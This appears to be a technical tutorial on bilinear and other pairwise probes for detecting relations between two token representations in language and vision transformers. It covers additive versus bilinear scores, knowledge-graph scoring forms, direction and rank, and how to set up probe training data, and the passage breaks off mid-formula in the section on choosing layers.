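# Bilinear and pairwise probes for relations between two token representations

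## Why relations between tokens need a pairwise readout

A pairwise probe is a small statistical model that takes the vectors a neural network has computed for two pieces of its input and scores whether some relation holds between those pieces. Researchers use such probes to find out what information the network's internal state contains at a given stage of processing, such as whether a noun is the subject of a verb. The usual probe multiplies one vector by a matrix and takes the dot product of the result with the other vector. A few lines of algebra are enough to prove that simpler probes cannot detect such relations.

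### Tokens, layers and probes

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector of d numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Feed-forward blocks compute their updates from one position at a time, while attention blocks move information between positions. The vector at a position after a given layer is the token representation at that layer. Because attention mixes in information from other positions, "bank" in a sentence about rivers gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. Vision transformers work the same way on square patches of an image.

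Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probing classifier as a function from a layer's representations to a property such as part of speech. Researchers fit it on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. The most common choice is a linear readout, which multiplies the vector x by a weight vector w, adds a constant b and compares the result with a threshold. This is often enough for properties of single words. For example, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy using a linear probe on the language model ELMo.

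A relation concerns two tokens, and four kinds matter here. In "The old dog chased the cat", a grammatical dependency links "dog" to "chased". In "Maria phoned because she was late", coreference links "she" to "Maria". In "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand", each person is an entity and each country an attribute, and a reader has to match each person to the right country. In "Paris is the capital of France", a fact links a subject to an object. The sentences about Alice and Paris look alike, but the information has different origins. The Alice example comes from the test sentences in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, where Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out that the network must form the link between Alice and her country in its activations as it processes the text, whereas factual recall draws on the weights.

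### What an additive score cannot do

The obvious way to extend a linear readout to two tokens is to lay their vectors end to end and fit a linear classifier to the 2d numbers. Half of its weights then apply to the first token and half to the second, so the score is

s(x, y) = a·x + c·y + b.

Take two entities A and B and two attributes r and q, and suppose that A goes with r and B with q. Adding up the scores of the two true pairs, and then of the two false ones, gives

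s(A, r) + s(B, q) = a·A + a·B + c·r + c·q + 2b

s(A, q) + s(B, r) = a·A + a·B + c·q + c·r + 2b.

The right-hand sides are equal. Suppose both true pairs score above some threshold t and both false pairs score at or below it. Then the first sum would exceed 2t and the second would not, which contradicts the equality. So no choice of weights can separate the true pairs from the false ones, regardless of how much training data is used.

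For example, let A and r both be the vector (1, 0), and let B and q both be (0, 1). The additive score uses a = (2, 1), c = (3, 1) and b = 0. The last column gives the bilinear score x^T M y with M as the identity matrix, which makes it the ordinary dot product.

| Pair | Does the relation hold? | Additive score | x^T M y, M = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, r | yes | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 |
| B, q | yes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
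| A, q | no | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| B, r | no | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 |

The additive scores of the true pairs sum to 7, and so do those of the false pairs. A threshold low enough to accept the pair B, q accepts all four pairs. A threshold of 4.5 classifies three of the four correctly, the most any additive score can achieve here, so a probe can reach 75% accuracy on four such pairs without comparing the tokens. The dot product classifies all four correctly with a threshold of 0.5, because each entity is orthogonal to the other one's attribute.

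In a real network an entity and its attribute seldom have the same vector, so M has to align them. If A and B are orthogonal unit vectors, and r and q are too, the matrix M = A r^T + B q^T yields the same scores of 1 and 0 whatever their directions. But that matrix stores only two fixed pairs, so it gives the wrong answer when another sentence puts Alice in Thailand. If a relation changes from one text to the next, a single M can work for every text only by comparing parts of the vectors that also change with the text. Feng and Steinhardt found such a part, a code shared by an entity and its attribute.

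The proof uses only the fact that the score splits into one part per token. It therefore covers f(x) + g(y) even when f and g are deep networks, and it covers a linear readout of the difference between two vectors, since w·(x − y) is w·x − w·y. It also holds if the sum passes through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability, because the order of the scores stays the same. It does not cover a network with a hidden layer that reads both vectors together, because the hidden units mix the two before the final sum, so concatenation itself is not the problem. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) object to concatenation more broadly, because it creates a space of token pairs instead of using the model's own token space, and because it performed weakly in some work on computer vision. But the earlier probes they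 list as using concatenation were hidden-layer networks and a nearest-neighbour classifier, none of them additive, so the proof does not explain why those probes failed.

The word "separable" has two senses that are easy to confuse here. Cao and colleagues call words that stand in different relations to a target word linearly separable if a linear boundary divides their regions in the space. By extension, true and false pairs are separable if some score and threshold can split them. Mathematicians also call a function of two variables separable when it breaks into one part for each variable. In the crossed case above, a score that is separable in the mathematicians' sense cannot split the true pairs from the false ones, so "additive" is the safer word for such a score.

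### Additive classifiers on real word pairs

The closest published form of the argument comes from work on hypernymy, the relation between "cat" and "animal". Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, studied linear classifiers on concatenated word vectors. Each word had one fixed vector, derived from counts of its grammatical neighbours. Roller and Erk split the weights into two halves, as above, and noted that no term connects the words. Levy and colleagues had already pointed out in 2015 that such a classifier will accept "sofa" and "animal" as a pair because "animal" is usually the name of a category.

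These classifiers did well on benchmarks because they had learned to detect words that behave like category names. Roller and Erk compared the weights for the category word with the contexts in which words occur, and found that they mostly matched phrases like "animals such as cats". The vectors do contain this information, but it is about only one word in the pair. As one would expect, the pattern was weaker in a data set whose false pairs were made by reshuffling the true ones, because being a category name no longer distinguishes true pairs from false ones there.

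Changing the scoring function is not enough. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016) used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can represent interactions. The forest still classified many switched pairs, such as "apple" with "animal" and "dog" with "fruit", as hypernym pairs, and up to all of them when the same words had served as hypernyms in training. The experimenters then added 3,200 switched pairs to the data, labelled as unrelated. The overall result fell from 90.7% to 84%, but the forest now misclassified only 576 of 6,400 unrelated pairs as hypernyms. It had originally failed because it could classify the training pairs without comparing the words.

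### Property, sum or interaction

A probe for "x is the subject of y" may score well for any of three reasons. It may detect only that y is a verb, which is a property of one token. It may add evidence that x is a noun to evidence that y is a verb, and this sum favours every noun–verb pair in the sentence. Or it may respond to the interaction between this noun and this verb, and its score tracks the relation only in this third case. In "The dog slept", all three give the same answer for "dog" and "slept". In "The dog slept and the cat ate", the first two would also favour "dog" as the subject of "ate", because the parts of speech are right even though the relation is false.

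A simple quantity measures the interaction. For any two true pairs, take the sum of their scores and subtract the scores of the two pairs that result from swapping partners:

I = s(A, r) + s(B, q) − s(A, q) − s(B, r).

For an additive score, I is always zero. For a bilinear score, it equals (A − B)^T M (r − q), which in the worked example is (1, −1)·(1, −1) = 2. Anything A and B have in common cancels, as does anything r and q have in common.

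A bilinear probe can reach good accuracy partly or wholly through single-token properties, even though its form permits more. If all the first-token vectors share a component m, then x^T M y contains the term m^T M y, which is a linear readout of the second token. Testing the probe on swapped pairs reveals this reliance on single-token properties, which may not be visible in overall accuracy.

The failure of an additive probe is weak evidence about the network. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object. Their linear probe, σ(Wx + Wy + b), where σ is the sigmoid, did markedly worse than a probe with a low-rank bilinear score. On the vision model DINOv2-Large, the bilinear probe reached 90.2% accuracy, while always answering "different" gives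 72.6%. Li and colleagues conclude from the comparison between probes that the network represents the relation in quadratic form. But whatever the network contained, the linear probe could not have correctly classified both the same-object pairs and the mixed pairs formed from two objects' patches. The bilinear probe's margin over 72.6% is better evidence that the patch vectors contain some information about shared objects.

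### When one token is enough

The proof limits what one kind of score can compute, but it doesn't limit what a single vector contains. Attention may already have combined information from the two tokens, computed the outcome and stored it at one of them. If the vector for "Thailand" includes a component that marks it as belonging to the second person named, a linear readout of that vector alone recovers relational information.

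Transformers do store some relations between tokens as properties of a single token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, expected that some dimensions of a token's vector would often hold information about other tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally", attention heads carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature that the researchers interpret as "last token was Aunt".

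The probes in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) handle a larger case, recovering the state of all 64 squares of a game board from a vector of 512 numbers. Matching states to squares is a binding problem, and ordinary linear probes solve it with 99% accuracy. They use a separate weight vector for each of the 192 combinations of square and state, or 98,304 weights in all. A factored probe, which gives each square and each state a small vector and combines the two bilinearly, came close to perfect accuracy with 56,582 weights. Enumerating every combination works here because the set of squares and states is fixed, but it is much less useful for sentences, which can name anyone.

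Facts allow a similar shortcut once the relation is fixed. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives a criterion for this. A linear classifier with a softmax (the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities) must be able to recover the network's exact distribution over the possible answers to a query from the representation of the context alone. For the context "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and a query about tense, the classifier would have to reproduce the high probability of "past". When a query about a subject meets the criterion, the object can be read as a property of the subject's vector.

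A pairwise readout is needed even when each token's label can be read linearly. Suppose linear readouts can recover "first" or "second" from every person and every country. To decide whether a person and a country go together, a probe must still check that their labels match. With (1, 0) for "first" and (0, 1) for "second", this is the example in the table, where the additive score fails and the dot product succeeds.

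### Why a bilinear score suits transformers

Attention itself computes a bilinear score. Each attention head multiplies the vector x at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the vector y at another position by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key determines, after comparison with the other positions, how much information moves from y to x. Elhage and colleagues write the two steps as one:

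(W_Q x)·(W_K y) = x^T (W_Q^T W_K) y.

An attention head scores two tokens x and y as x^T M y, with M = W_Q^T W_K. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the rank of M cannot exceed the head's dimension. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common head dimensions, while token vectors in large models can have tens of thousands of dimensions. A head therefore compares two tokens along comparatively few directions. A low-rank bilinear probe has the same form.

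Kamath and colleagues used this structure to decompose attention scores. They wrote each token's vector as a sum of interpretable features, so the score becomes a sum of interactions between a feature at one token and a feature at the other. When "Mary" appears again in a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the "Mary" feature at the current position interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the earlier "Sue". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak, so the comparison uses at least two directions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which a "pointer" at a later token aligns with an "address" at an earlier one after W_Q and W_K transform them.

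If a network makes a relation available to its attention heads, a bilinear probe is a sensible way to look for it, but this is still a guess. Kamath and colleagues caution that rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, change the matrix depending on the tokens' positions, and that many models normalise the vectors before applying attention. The matrix a researcher fits also may not resemble that of any actual head, and Belinkov stresses that a probe can succeed on information the network never uses.

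The bilinear score is the sum of M_ij x_i y_j over all i and j. It is a linear classifier whose inputs are the d² products of one coordinate from each token, which places it between linear maps and deep classifiers. When x is fixed, the score becomes (M^T x)·y, a linear readout of the second token whose weights depend on the first. Cao and colleagues use this geometry to ask whether the words related to a given target occupy their own region. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) applies the bilinear form to facts, alongside an affine map and a vector offset.

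A bilinear score can capture more than an additive one, but it needs more parameters. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, an additive score has 2,001 parameters and an unrestricted bilinear score has a million. A bilinear score still can't process each token's vector non-linearly. For instance, it cannot ignore a coordinate until it passes some level, as a hidden layer can. On the task of finding each word's grammatical head in ELMo's representations, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe reached 89.0% with default settings, against 92.3% for a classifier with one hidden layer and 93.9% for one with two. The higher accuracy may reflect information in ELMo that the bilinear probe misses, or only the deeper classifiers' greater capacity to learn the task themselves.

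## Choosing how to score a pair

Additive and bilinear scores are two of nine forms that a pairwise probe commonly takes. The form determines which relations the probe could detect even with unlimited data, and how many parameters it has to learn. The table lists the nine roughly from least to most expressive. The parameter counts are for token representations of 4,096 numbers, the width of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which Cao and colleagues probed. Each count includes the threshold b, which is a single constant, except in the affine map, where b is a vector. B, U and V have 64 rows, and the network has 64 hidden units.

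| Form | Score | Parameters | A relation it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | a·x + c·y + b | 8,193 | Any crossed pairing (A with r and B with q, but not A with q or B with r) |
| Translation | −‖x + v − y‖² + b | 4,097 | "Is married to", which holds both ways but never between a token and itself |
| Diagonal | Σ m_i x_i y_i + b | 4,097 | "Is the parent of" |
| Squared distance | −‖Bx − By‖² + b | 262,145 | "Is the parent of" |
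| Low-rank bilinear | (Ux)·(Vy) + b | 524,289 | Some irregular relations among about 2,100 tokens |
| Full bilinear | x^T M y + b | 16,777,217 | "y is a verb", if both x and −x occur as first tokens |
| Biaffine | x^T M y + a·x + c·y + b | 16,785,409 | "Has the same number as", if a single coordinate stores the number |
| Affine relation map | closeness of y to Wx + b | 16,781,312 | "Has the child", for a parent of two, if y must equal the output |
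| Small network | w·ReLU(Px + Qy + h) + b | 524,417 | Rank-64 comparisons in general |

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

### How the forms are related

Most of these forms come from research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as (Paris, capital of, France). To predict missing facts, researchers give each entity a vector and each relation its own parameters, then fit both so that true facts score higher than false ones. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* traces the affine map to Paccanaro and Hinton's linear relational embedding of 2002. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel introduced the full bilinear score, RESCAL, in 2011, with one unrestricted matrix per relation. The translation score, TransE, dates from 2013. In *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014),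 Yang, Yih and colleagues kept only the diagonal of RESCAL's matrix, a form now called DistMult.

Knowledge-graph models learn their entity vectors, whereas a probe has to use the network's vectors as they are. This matters most for the diagonal score, which compares each coordinate of x only with the same coordinate of y. Training can arrange entity vectors so that the information to be compared is in the same coordinate, but nothing guarantees this for a language model's hidden states. Rotating the whole space by a matrix R might make a diagonal probe stop working, while a full or low-rank probe could replace its matrix M with R M R^T and give exactly the same scores.

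Expanding the translation score shows how little of it is learned comparison:

−‖x + v − y‖² = 2x·y − 2v·x + 2v·y − ‖x‖² − ‖y‖² − ‖v‖².

Only the term 2x·y involves both tokens, and it doesn't contain v, so the interaction I from the previous section is 2(A − B)·(r − q) for any v. Fitting v cannot change how the probe compares the tokens, so a translation probe handles crossed pairs only if the network's representations are already arranged suitably.

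The squared distance lets the probe learn the comparison. With G = B^T B,

−‖Bx − By‖² = 2x^T G y − x^T G x − y^T G y,

which is a bilinear term plus one term for each token. It suits relations that come in degrees, such as the number of steps between two words in a parse tree, which the structural probe for syntax tries to reproduce. If Bx has the same length for every token, the last two terms are constants and the distance ranks pairs exactly as the symmetric bilinear score x^T G y does.

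If the vectors differ in length, a squared distance can capture some relations that a biaffine score cannot. Suppose one coordinate stores a number, and the relation holds between tokens with the same number. For a fixed y, a biaffine score is linear in x, so its value at 2 is the average of its values at 1 and 3, and it cannot accept 2 while rejecting both 1 and 3. A squared distance can, because it contains x². The nine forms therefore cannot be ordered so that each one expresses everything the previous one can.

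Adding coordinates to the vectors removes many of these differences. A biaffine score on x and y is a plain bilinear score on the two vectors with a 1 appended to each, because the extra row and column of M hold a, b and c. If each vector's squared length is appended as well, the bilinear score can also reproduce a translation. *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (Wang, Gemulla and Li, 2017) uses a similar construction to prove that RESCAL with vectors of size 2r + 1 can match every ranking that TransE produces with size r. TransE cannot match every RESCAL ranking, because it gives every entity paired with itself the same score, −‖v‖². RESCAL also contains DistMult and ComplEx. *LowFER* (2020) lists the published results of this kind.

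These proofs let the entity vectors differ between the two models, so they show that a full bilinear probe contains a translation probe on the same hidden states only if the builder appends the extra numbers.

### Rank and memorisation

A low-rank score is x^T M y with M = U^T V. At rank 64, U and V together have about 3% as many parameters as a full matrix. The saving disappears at rank 2,048, where they have as many as M.

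A probe can sometimes have a much lower rank than the table of true pairs it has to recover. In marriage, each person matches exactly one other, so the table for n people is a reordered identity matrix, which has rank n. But a probe only has to score true pairs above a threshold and false pairs below it. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that rank 3 is enough for this, regardless of n. If each couple has its own point on a unit circle, the dot product is 1 for two people in the same couple and less than 1 for people in different couples, so a threshold just below 1 picks out the couples. The circle uses two dimensions and the threshold accounts for the third. Adding couples to the circle shrinks the gap between true and false pairs, so a noisy representation will need more than three dimensions.

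Irregular relations can require a much higher rank. Wang and colleagues use a theorem from 1985 to show that, for every N, some relation among N entities cannot be represented by any bilinear score of rank below N/32. So a rank-64 probe must fail on some relation among about 2,100 tokens, however the network arranges their vectors, and a full matrix at d = 4,096 must fail on some relation among about 131,000. The theorem does not imply that relations this irregular occur in language.

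A full matrix is more likely to overfit than underfit. It is a linear probe on the outer product of the two vectors, with one weight for each product x_i y_j, so vectors of 4,096 numbers require 16,777,216 weights. If the vectors of n tokens are linearly independent, a matrix M can be found to fit any set of scores for their n² ordered pairs. A full matrix could thus fit arbitrary labels on every pair among 4,096 tokens at this width, so a perfect training score on such data is no evidence about the network. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse* fitted its matrices to 1,250 people with vectors of 896 numbers. With more people than dimensions, an exact fit was not guaranteed, and the test used different families. Cao and colleagues fitted seven full matrices at once on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with more than 117 million parameters in total, and subtracted the score of an identical probe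 trained on random vectors.

Yang and colleagues found that more flexible scores perform worse when data are scarce. They trained five scores on FB15k, a set of facts from the Freebase knowledge graph with 1,345 relations and about 440 facts per relation. With vectors of size 100, a full matrix has 10,000 parameters per relation. The diagonal score placed the right entity in the top ten for 57.7% of test queries, compared with 51.9% for the full matrix and 49.0% for the full matrix with linear terms. A neural tensor network, which adds a non-linear layer to several bilinear and linear terms, reached 41.4%.

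On WordNet, a database of word meanings with about 8,400 facts for each of 18 relations, the full matrix scored 0.89 and the diagonal 0.83 on mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position). The diagonal did slightly better on top-ten accuracy. In a probe, the coordinates may not line up, so a low-rank matrix is a safer way to reduce the number of parameters than a diagonal one.

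### Direction

"Maria is the parent of Tom" is true in one order only. Whether a bilinear score can register this depends on how its matrix changes under transposition. Any M is the sum of a symmetric part S = (M + M^T)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (M − M^T)/2. Swapping the tokens leaves the score from S unchanged and reverses the sign of the score from K, so

x^T M y − y^T M x = 2x^T K y.

For example, suppose the parent's vector is (1, 0), the child's is (0, 1), and M is all zeros except for a 1 in the top right corner.

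| Order | Score from S | Score from K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent, child | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| child, parent | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If M is symmetric, K is zero and both orders of a pair score 0.5, so no threshold can separate "Maria is the parent of Tom" from "Tom is the parent of Maria". All diagonal matrices and squared distances have this limitation.

The same problem affects any probe that sends both tokens through the same linear map B and takes the dot product, because M is then B^T B, which is symmetric. It is easy to build such a probe by accident. The "bilinear" option in *GLiNER-Relex* (Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues, 2026), a system that extracts relations from text, has this form. That system uses it only to select which pairs of entities to examine further, so ignoring direction does little harm. It would fail as a probe for parenthood, because it gives the same score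 whichever token is the parent. Using separate matrices U and V for the two tokens solves the problem.

ComplEx, the model that Trouillon and colleagues introduced, gets direction more cheaply. It uses complex numbers, but an equivalent version in real numbers groups the coordinates in twos and gives each group two weights, p and q:

p(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) + q(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

The p term is symmetric and the q term antisymmetric. At d = 4,096 the formula has 4,097 parameters including the constant, the same as a diagonal matrix. It also has the same drawback for probing, because nothing makes a network store matching information in the coordinates that the formula groups. In a test on 30 invented entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation, Trouillon and colleagues found that DistMult predicted only the symmetric one correctly. RESCAL can represent both, but it soon overfitted as its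 rank grew.

A test set can hide the fact that a symmetric score ignores the order of a pair. According to *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017), DistMult does well on FB15k because few of the test facts are asymmetric. This weakens the evidence that Yang and colleagues' results provide for the diagonal score. A symmetric probe for parenthood will also appear to work if its test set contains no reversed pairs.

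#### Direction from single tokens

Single-token terms can also make the score depend on the order of the pair. For a biaffine score, the difference between the two orders is 2x^T K y + (a − c)·(x − y). For a translation it is 4v·(y − x), which depends only on how far each token lies along v. This works if, for example, general words always lie further along v than specific ones. It cannot work for a relation that runs in a circle, such as rock, paper and scissors, because the differences around the circle sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. An antisymmetric matrix can represent such a relation. If the three tokens are unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, the score x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is 0.87 for each winning order and −0.87 for each losing one.

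Translations also fail on relations that hold both ways. If y = x + v and x = y + v, then 2v = 0, so v is zero and the two vectors are identical. Allowing some error does not fix this. The squared errors for the two orders add up to 2‖x − y‖² + 2‖v‖², so a threshold that accepts both orders must allow a squared error of at least ‖x − y‖² + ‖v‖². A token paired with itself has a squared error of only ‖v‖², so a probe for marriage, for example, would label each person as their own spouse. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) describes the same constraint geometrically, as a requirement that the difference between two symmetrically related entities be orthogonal to the relation's vector.

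*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse* found translational structure only for husband and wife, which it calls a symmetric relation. Its data has separate relations for "husband" and "wife", each with its own vector, and one vector can be the negative of the other. The result therefore doesn't show that a single vector can represent a symmetric relation, and one vector for "spouse" would still fail.

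#### Inverses and the swap test

Transposing the matrix of a bilinear score gives a score for the inverse relation. Since x^T M y = y^T M^T x, if M scores "parent of", then M^T scores "child of". *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse* reports high accuracy when predicting inverse relations with the transposes of its fitted matrices, in a model that had learned to infer reversed facts. For exact inverses such as husband and wife, the transposed matrix gives the same two people the same score, so the only new thing this test shows is that the scores also rank candidates well when the search runs from object to subject.

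An unrestricted M can represent direction, but a fitted M may not. Cao and colleagues swapped the words in each test pair and counted the pair as correct only if the probe named the right relation in one order and its reverse in the other. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, after subtracting the random-vector control, the score was 0.18 for hypernymy, 0.05 for antonymy and 0.02 for synonymy. These scores don't measure direction alone, because errors in naming the relation also lower them.

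The low scores for antonymy and synonymy may partly reflect the training data. Cao and colleagues kept each pair in only one order to avoid revealing the symmetry, so the data did not push those matrices towards being symmetric. Someone who already knows that a relation is symmetric can impose M = M^T, which nearly halves the number of parameters, to 8,390,657. But the constraint then guarantees that the score passes a swap test, so the test is no longer evidence about the network.

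### One object or several

An affine relation map predicts the object's vector as Wx + b, where x is the subject's vector. Studies of factual recall often estimate W and b from the model's derivatives, but a researcher can also fit them by least squares. Either way, each subject gets a single output. A person has one birthplace but may have several children, and Wx + b cannot equal two different vectors.

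When a subject has several objects, a least-squares fit predicts their average. Suppose a subject has two objects, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an unrelated token lies at (0.4, 0.4). The fitted output is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to the unrelated token than to either object.

| Token | Distance from the output | Dot product with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Object at (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Object at (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
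| Unrelated, at (0.4, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.4 |

Distance to the map's output ranks the unrelated token first, while the dot product with the same output ranks both objects above it. Distance fails here because it treats the output as the location of the answer. A dot-product score only has to put every object on the right side of a boundary, and the objects can be far apart there. For any fixed subject, that boundary is flat, so a token exactly halfway between two accepted objects gets their average score and the probe accepts it too.

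Scoring an affine map by dot product makes it almost a biaffine score:

(Wx + b)·y = x^T W^T y + b·y.

Only the term for x alone is missing, and it doesn't affect how a probe ranks objects for a given subject. *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings* (2017) uses both views. It describes a relation as a linear map that takes the subject close to the object, then scores facts with the corresponding bilinear form.

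Knowledge graphs provide a partial test. Yang and colleagues compared translation with the diagonal score on the more frequent Freebase relations, grouped by how many subjects and objects each relation links. The figures are top-ten accuracy in percent.

| Task | Translation | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object when subjects have many | 17.4 | 46.7 |
| Find a subject when objects have many | 21.1 | 42.9 |
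| Find the object when subjects have one and objects have many subjects | 83.2 | 81.0 |

Translation does badly when there are many right answers and slightly better than the diagonal score in the last row, as the geometric argument would suggest. But the contrast in the worked example cannot explain the gap, because Yang and colleagues rescaled all entity vectors to length 1. For vectors of equal length, distance from a point and dot product with that point give the same ranking. A likelier reason is that the diagonal score can give zero weight to a coordinate in which a subject's objects differ, while adding v cannot remove a coordinate's effect for all subjects.

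### What parsers add

The biaffine score owes its popularity to dependency parsing, where a program has to find each word's grammatical head. Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, scored a candidate head y for a word x as

y^T U x + u·y.

The bilinear term measures how well these two words fit together. The other term reflects how likely y is to have any dependents, which is high for verbs and low for punctuation. A bilinear score without the other term cannot always capture this preference. Since s(x, y) + s(−x, y) = 2b for every y, it cannot accept all verbs and reject all nouns for both x and −x. In practice, a component that all first-token vectors share can partly make up for the missing term.

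Dozat and Manning's formula has no term for x alone because they choose among heads for a given x, and such a term would change every candidate's score by the same amount. *Concurrent Parsing of Constituency and Dependency* (2019) includes terms for both words and a constant, but the extra terms cancel when the parser chooses a head. They matter when it labels a dependency, because each label has its own weights. *Working Hard or Hardly Working* (2019) writes out both formulas, with only a head term in the score for finding the head and terms for both words in the label score. A probe that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each pair needs the constant and the terms for both words, because they don't cancel.

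In Dozat and Manning's own comparison, the choice of scoring form had little effect on accuracy in finding heads. The figures are the percentages of words given the correct head, and given both the correct head and label, on a standard English test set.

| Classifier | Correct head | Correct head and label |
|---|---|---|
| Biaffine, after a small non-linear layer for each word | 95.75 | 94.22 |
| Biaffine, directly on the encoder's vectors | 95.74 | 94.00 |
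| Hidden-layer network on concatenated vectors | 95.53 | 93.91 |

The network did worse by a statistically significant margin, but Dozat and Manning had to shrink its hidden layer to fit in memory. They also trained the encoder together with each classifier, so the encoder could adapt to each form of score. A frozen language model cannot adapt, so the choice of score may matter more for a probe. The small non-linear layers in the first row are another reason not to copy a parser's whole design. A probe that includes them is no longer bilinear in the token representations, so its success would not show that a bilinear comparison is enough.

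In *Attending to All Mention Pairs for Full Abstract Biological Relation Extraction*, Verga, Strubell and colleagues (2017) applied the parser's score to relations between chemicals and diseases, and noted that it is related to RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx. Their system makes two versions of each token, one for each role in the relation, so the score can depend on the relation's direction. It scores every pair of mentions in a document, then combines the scores for the same two entities with a smooth version of the maximum. A probe could do the same for entities that a text names several times.

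A network applied to the concatenated vectors models the interaction between the two tokens through its hidden layer. Hidden units that each compute a nonlinear function of a weighted sum can together approximate a product, as the identity (p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq illustrates. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous score. With 64 hidden units, its score depends on the pair only through 64 weighted sums, while a rank-64 bilinear score depends on 64 numbers from each token. The network therefore cannot reproduce the bilinear score in general, even though the two have nearly the same number of parameters.

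The hidden layer must be non-linear for this to work. Stepanov and colleagues report that projecting the concatenated pair gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency, and they used it in their released model. They describe the projection as a linear layer with dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes some values. If no non-linear step follows, their score for a given relation label in a given text is a sum of one term for each entity. It would then fail, for example, to distinguish the married couples from the mismatched pairs in a sentence about two marriages.

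### Matching the score to the relation

The last table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of relation. "Symmetric low-rank" means x^T B^T D B y, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries may be negative.

| Property of the relation | Suitable score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May depend only on each token's own properties | Additive, as a baseline | Its interaction I is always zero |
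| Holds both ways, as in "same entity" | Symmetric low-rank | Swapping the tokens cannot change the score |
| Comes in degrees, as in steps through a tree | Squared distance after a linear map | Identical tokens are at distance zero, and the probe learns which directions count |
| Holds one way, as in "parent of" | Low-rank with separate U and V | M can have an antisymmetric part |
| Holds one way along a common scale, as in "more general than" | Translation, or a symmetric score plus linear terms | One direction in the space can supply the order |
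| Some tokens take part far more often than others, as verbs do in dependencies | Biaffine | The linear terms absorb the difference, leaving M to compare the tokens |
| Each subject has one object, and the aim is to predict its vector | Affine relation map | It outputs a vector that the researcher can inspect or insert into the network |
| A subject has many objects | Bilinear or biaffine | Objects need only lie on the same side of a boundary |
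| Depends on a threshold or a combination of features within one token | Small non-linear network | Bilinear scores are linear in each token |

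## Building the pairs and fitting the probe

A researcher turns a scoring function into a probe by fitting it to labelled pairs of vectors. This takes six decisions, in this order: which token stands for a name, which layer to read, which false pairs to include, how to divide the pairs between training and test, which loss to minimise, and which metric to report. A mistake in choosing the false pairs or dividing the data can produce a high score even if the network does not encode the relation.

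### Choosing the token

The name "Emily Scott Wall" takes up at least three tokens, but the probe takes only one vector per name. In a causal language model, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the usual choice is the vector at the last token, the only one in the name that can reflect all of it. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) describes the final token as a common starting point for probing such models, although there it represents a whole prompt. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, which trained models on invented families, uses the last token of each name. All ten members of a family share that token, so any differences between their vectors must have come through attention.

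The alternative is to average the vectors of all the pieces. Cao and colleagues did this for their nouns. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) did the same in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, a study of hypernymy in the language model BERT. A bilinear score is linear in each vector, so the score of two averages equals the average score over all pairs of pieces, one from each expression. In a causal model, some of those pieces are uninformative or misleading. For example, the vector for "Paris" in "Paris Hilton" cannot reflect the surname that follows. BERT uses context from both directions, so the vector for every piece can reflect the whole name and averaging does less harm.

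The order of the two tokens also matters in causal models. In "Alice lives in France", the vector at "Alice" is the same whatever country comes next. A probe can match the two tokens only if the vector at "France" encodes something that corresponds to what the vector at "Alice" already encoded. If the text mentions Alice again later, that mention may be the better token to probe.

### Choosing the layer

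The simplest approach is to fit a separate probe at every layer and compare them. A cheaper one is to learn a weighted average of the layers along with the probe. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) uses this method, in which token i gets the vector

ē_i = γ Σ_l w_l e_i^l,

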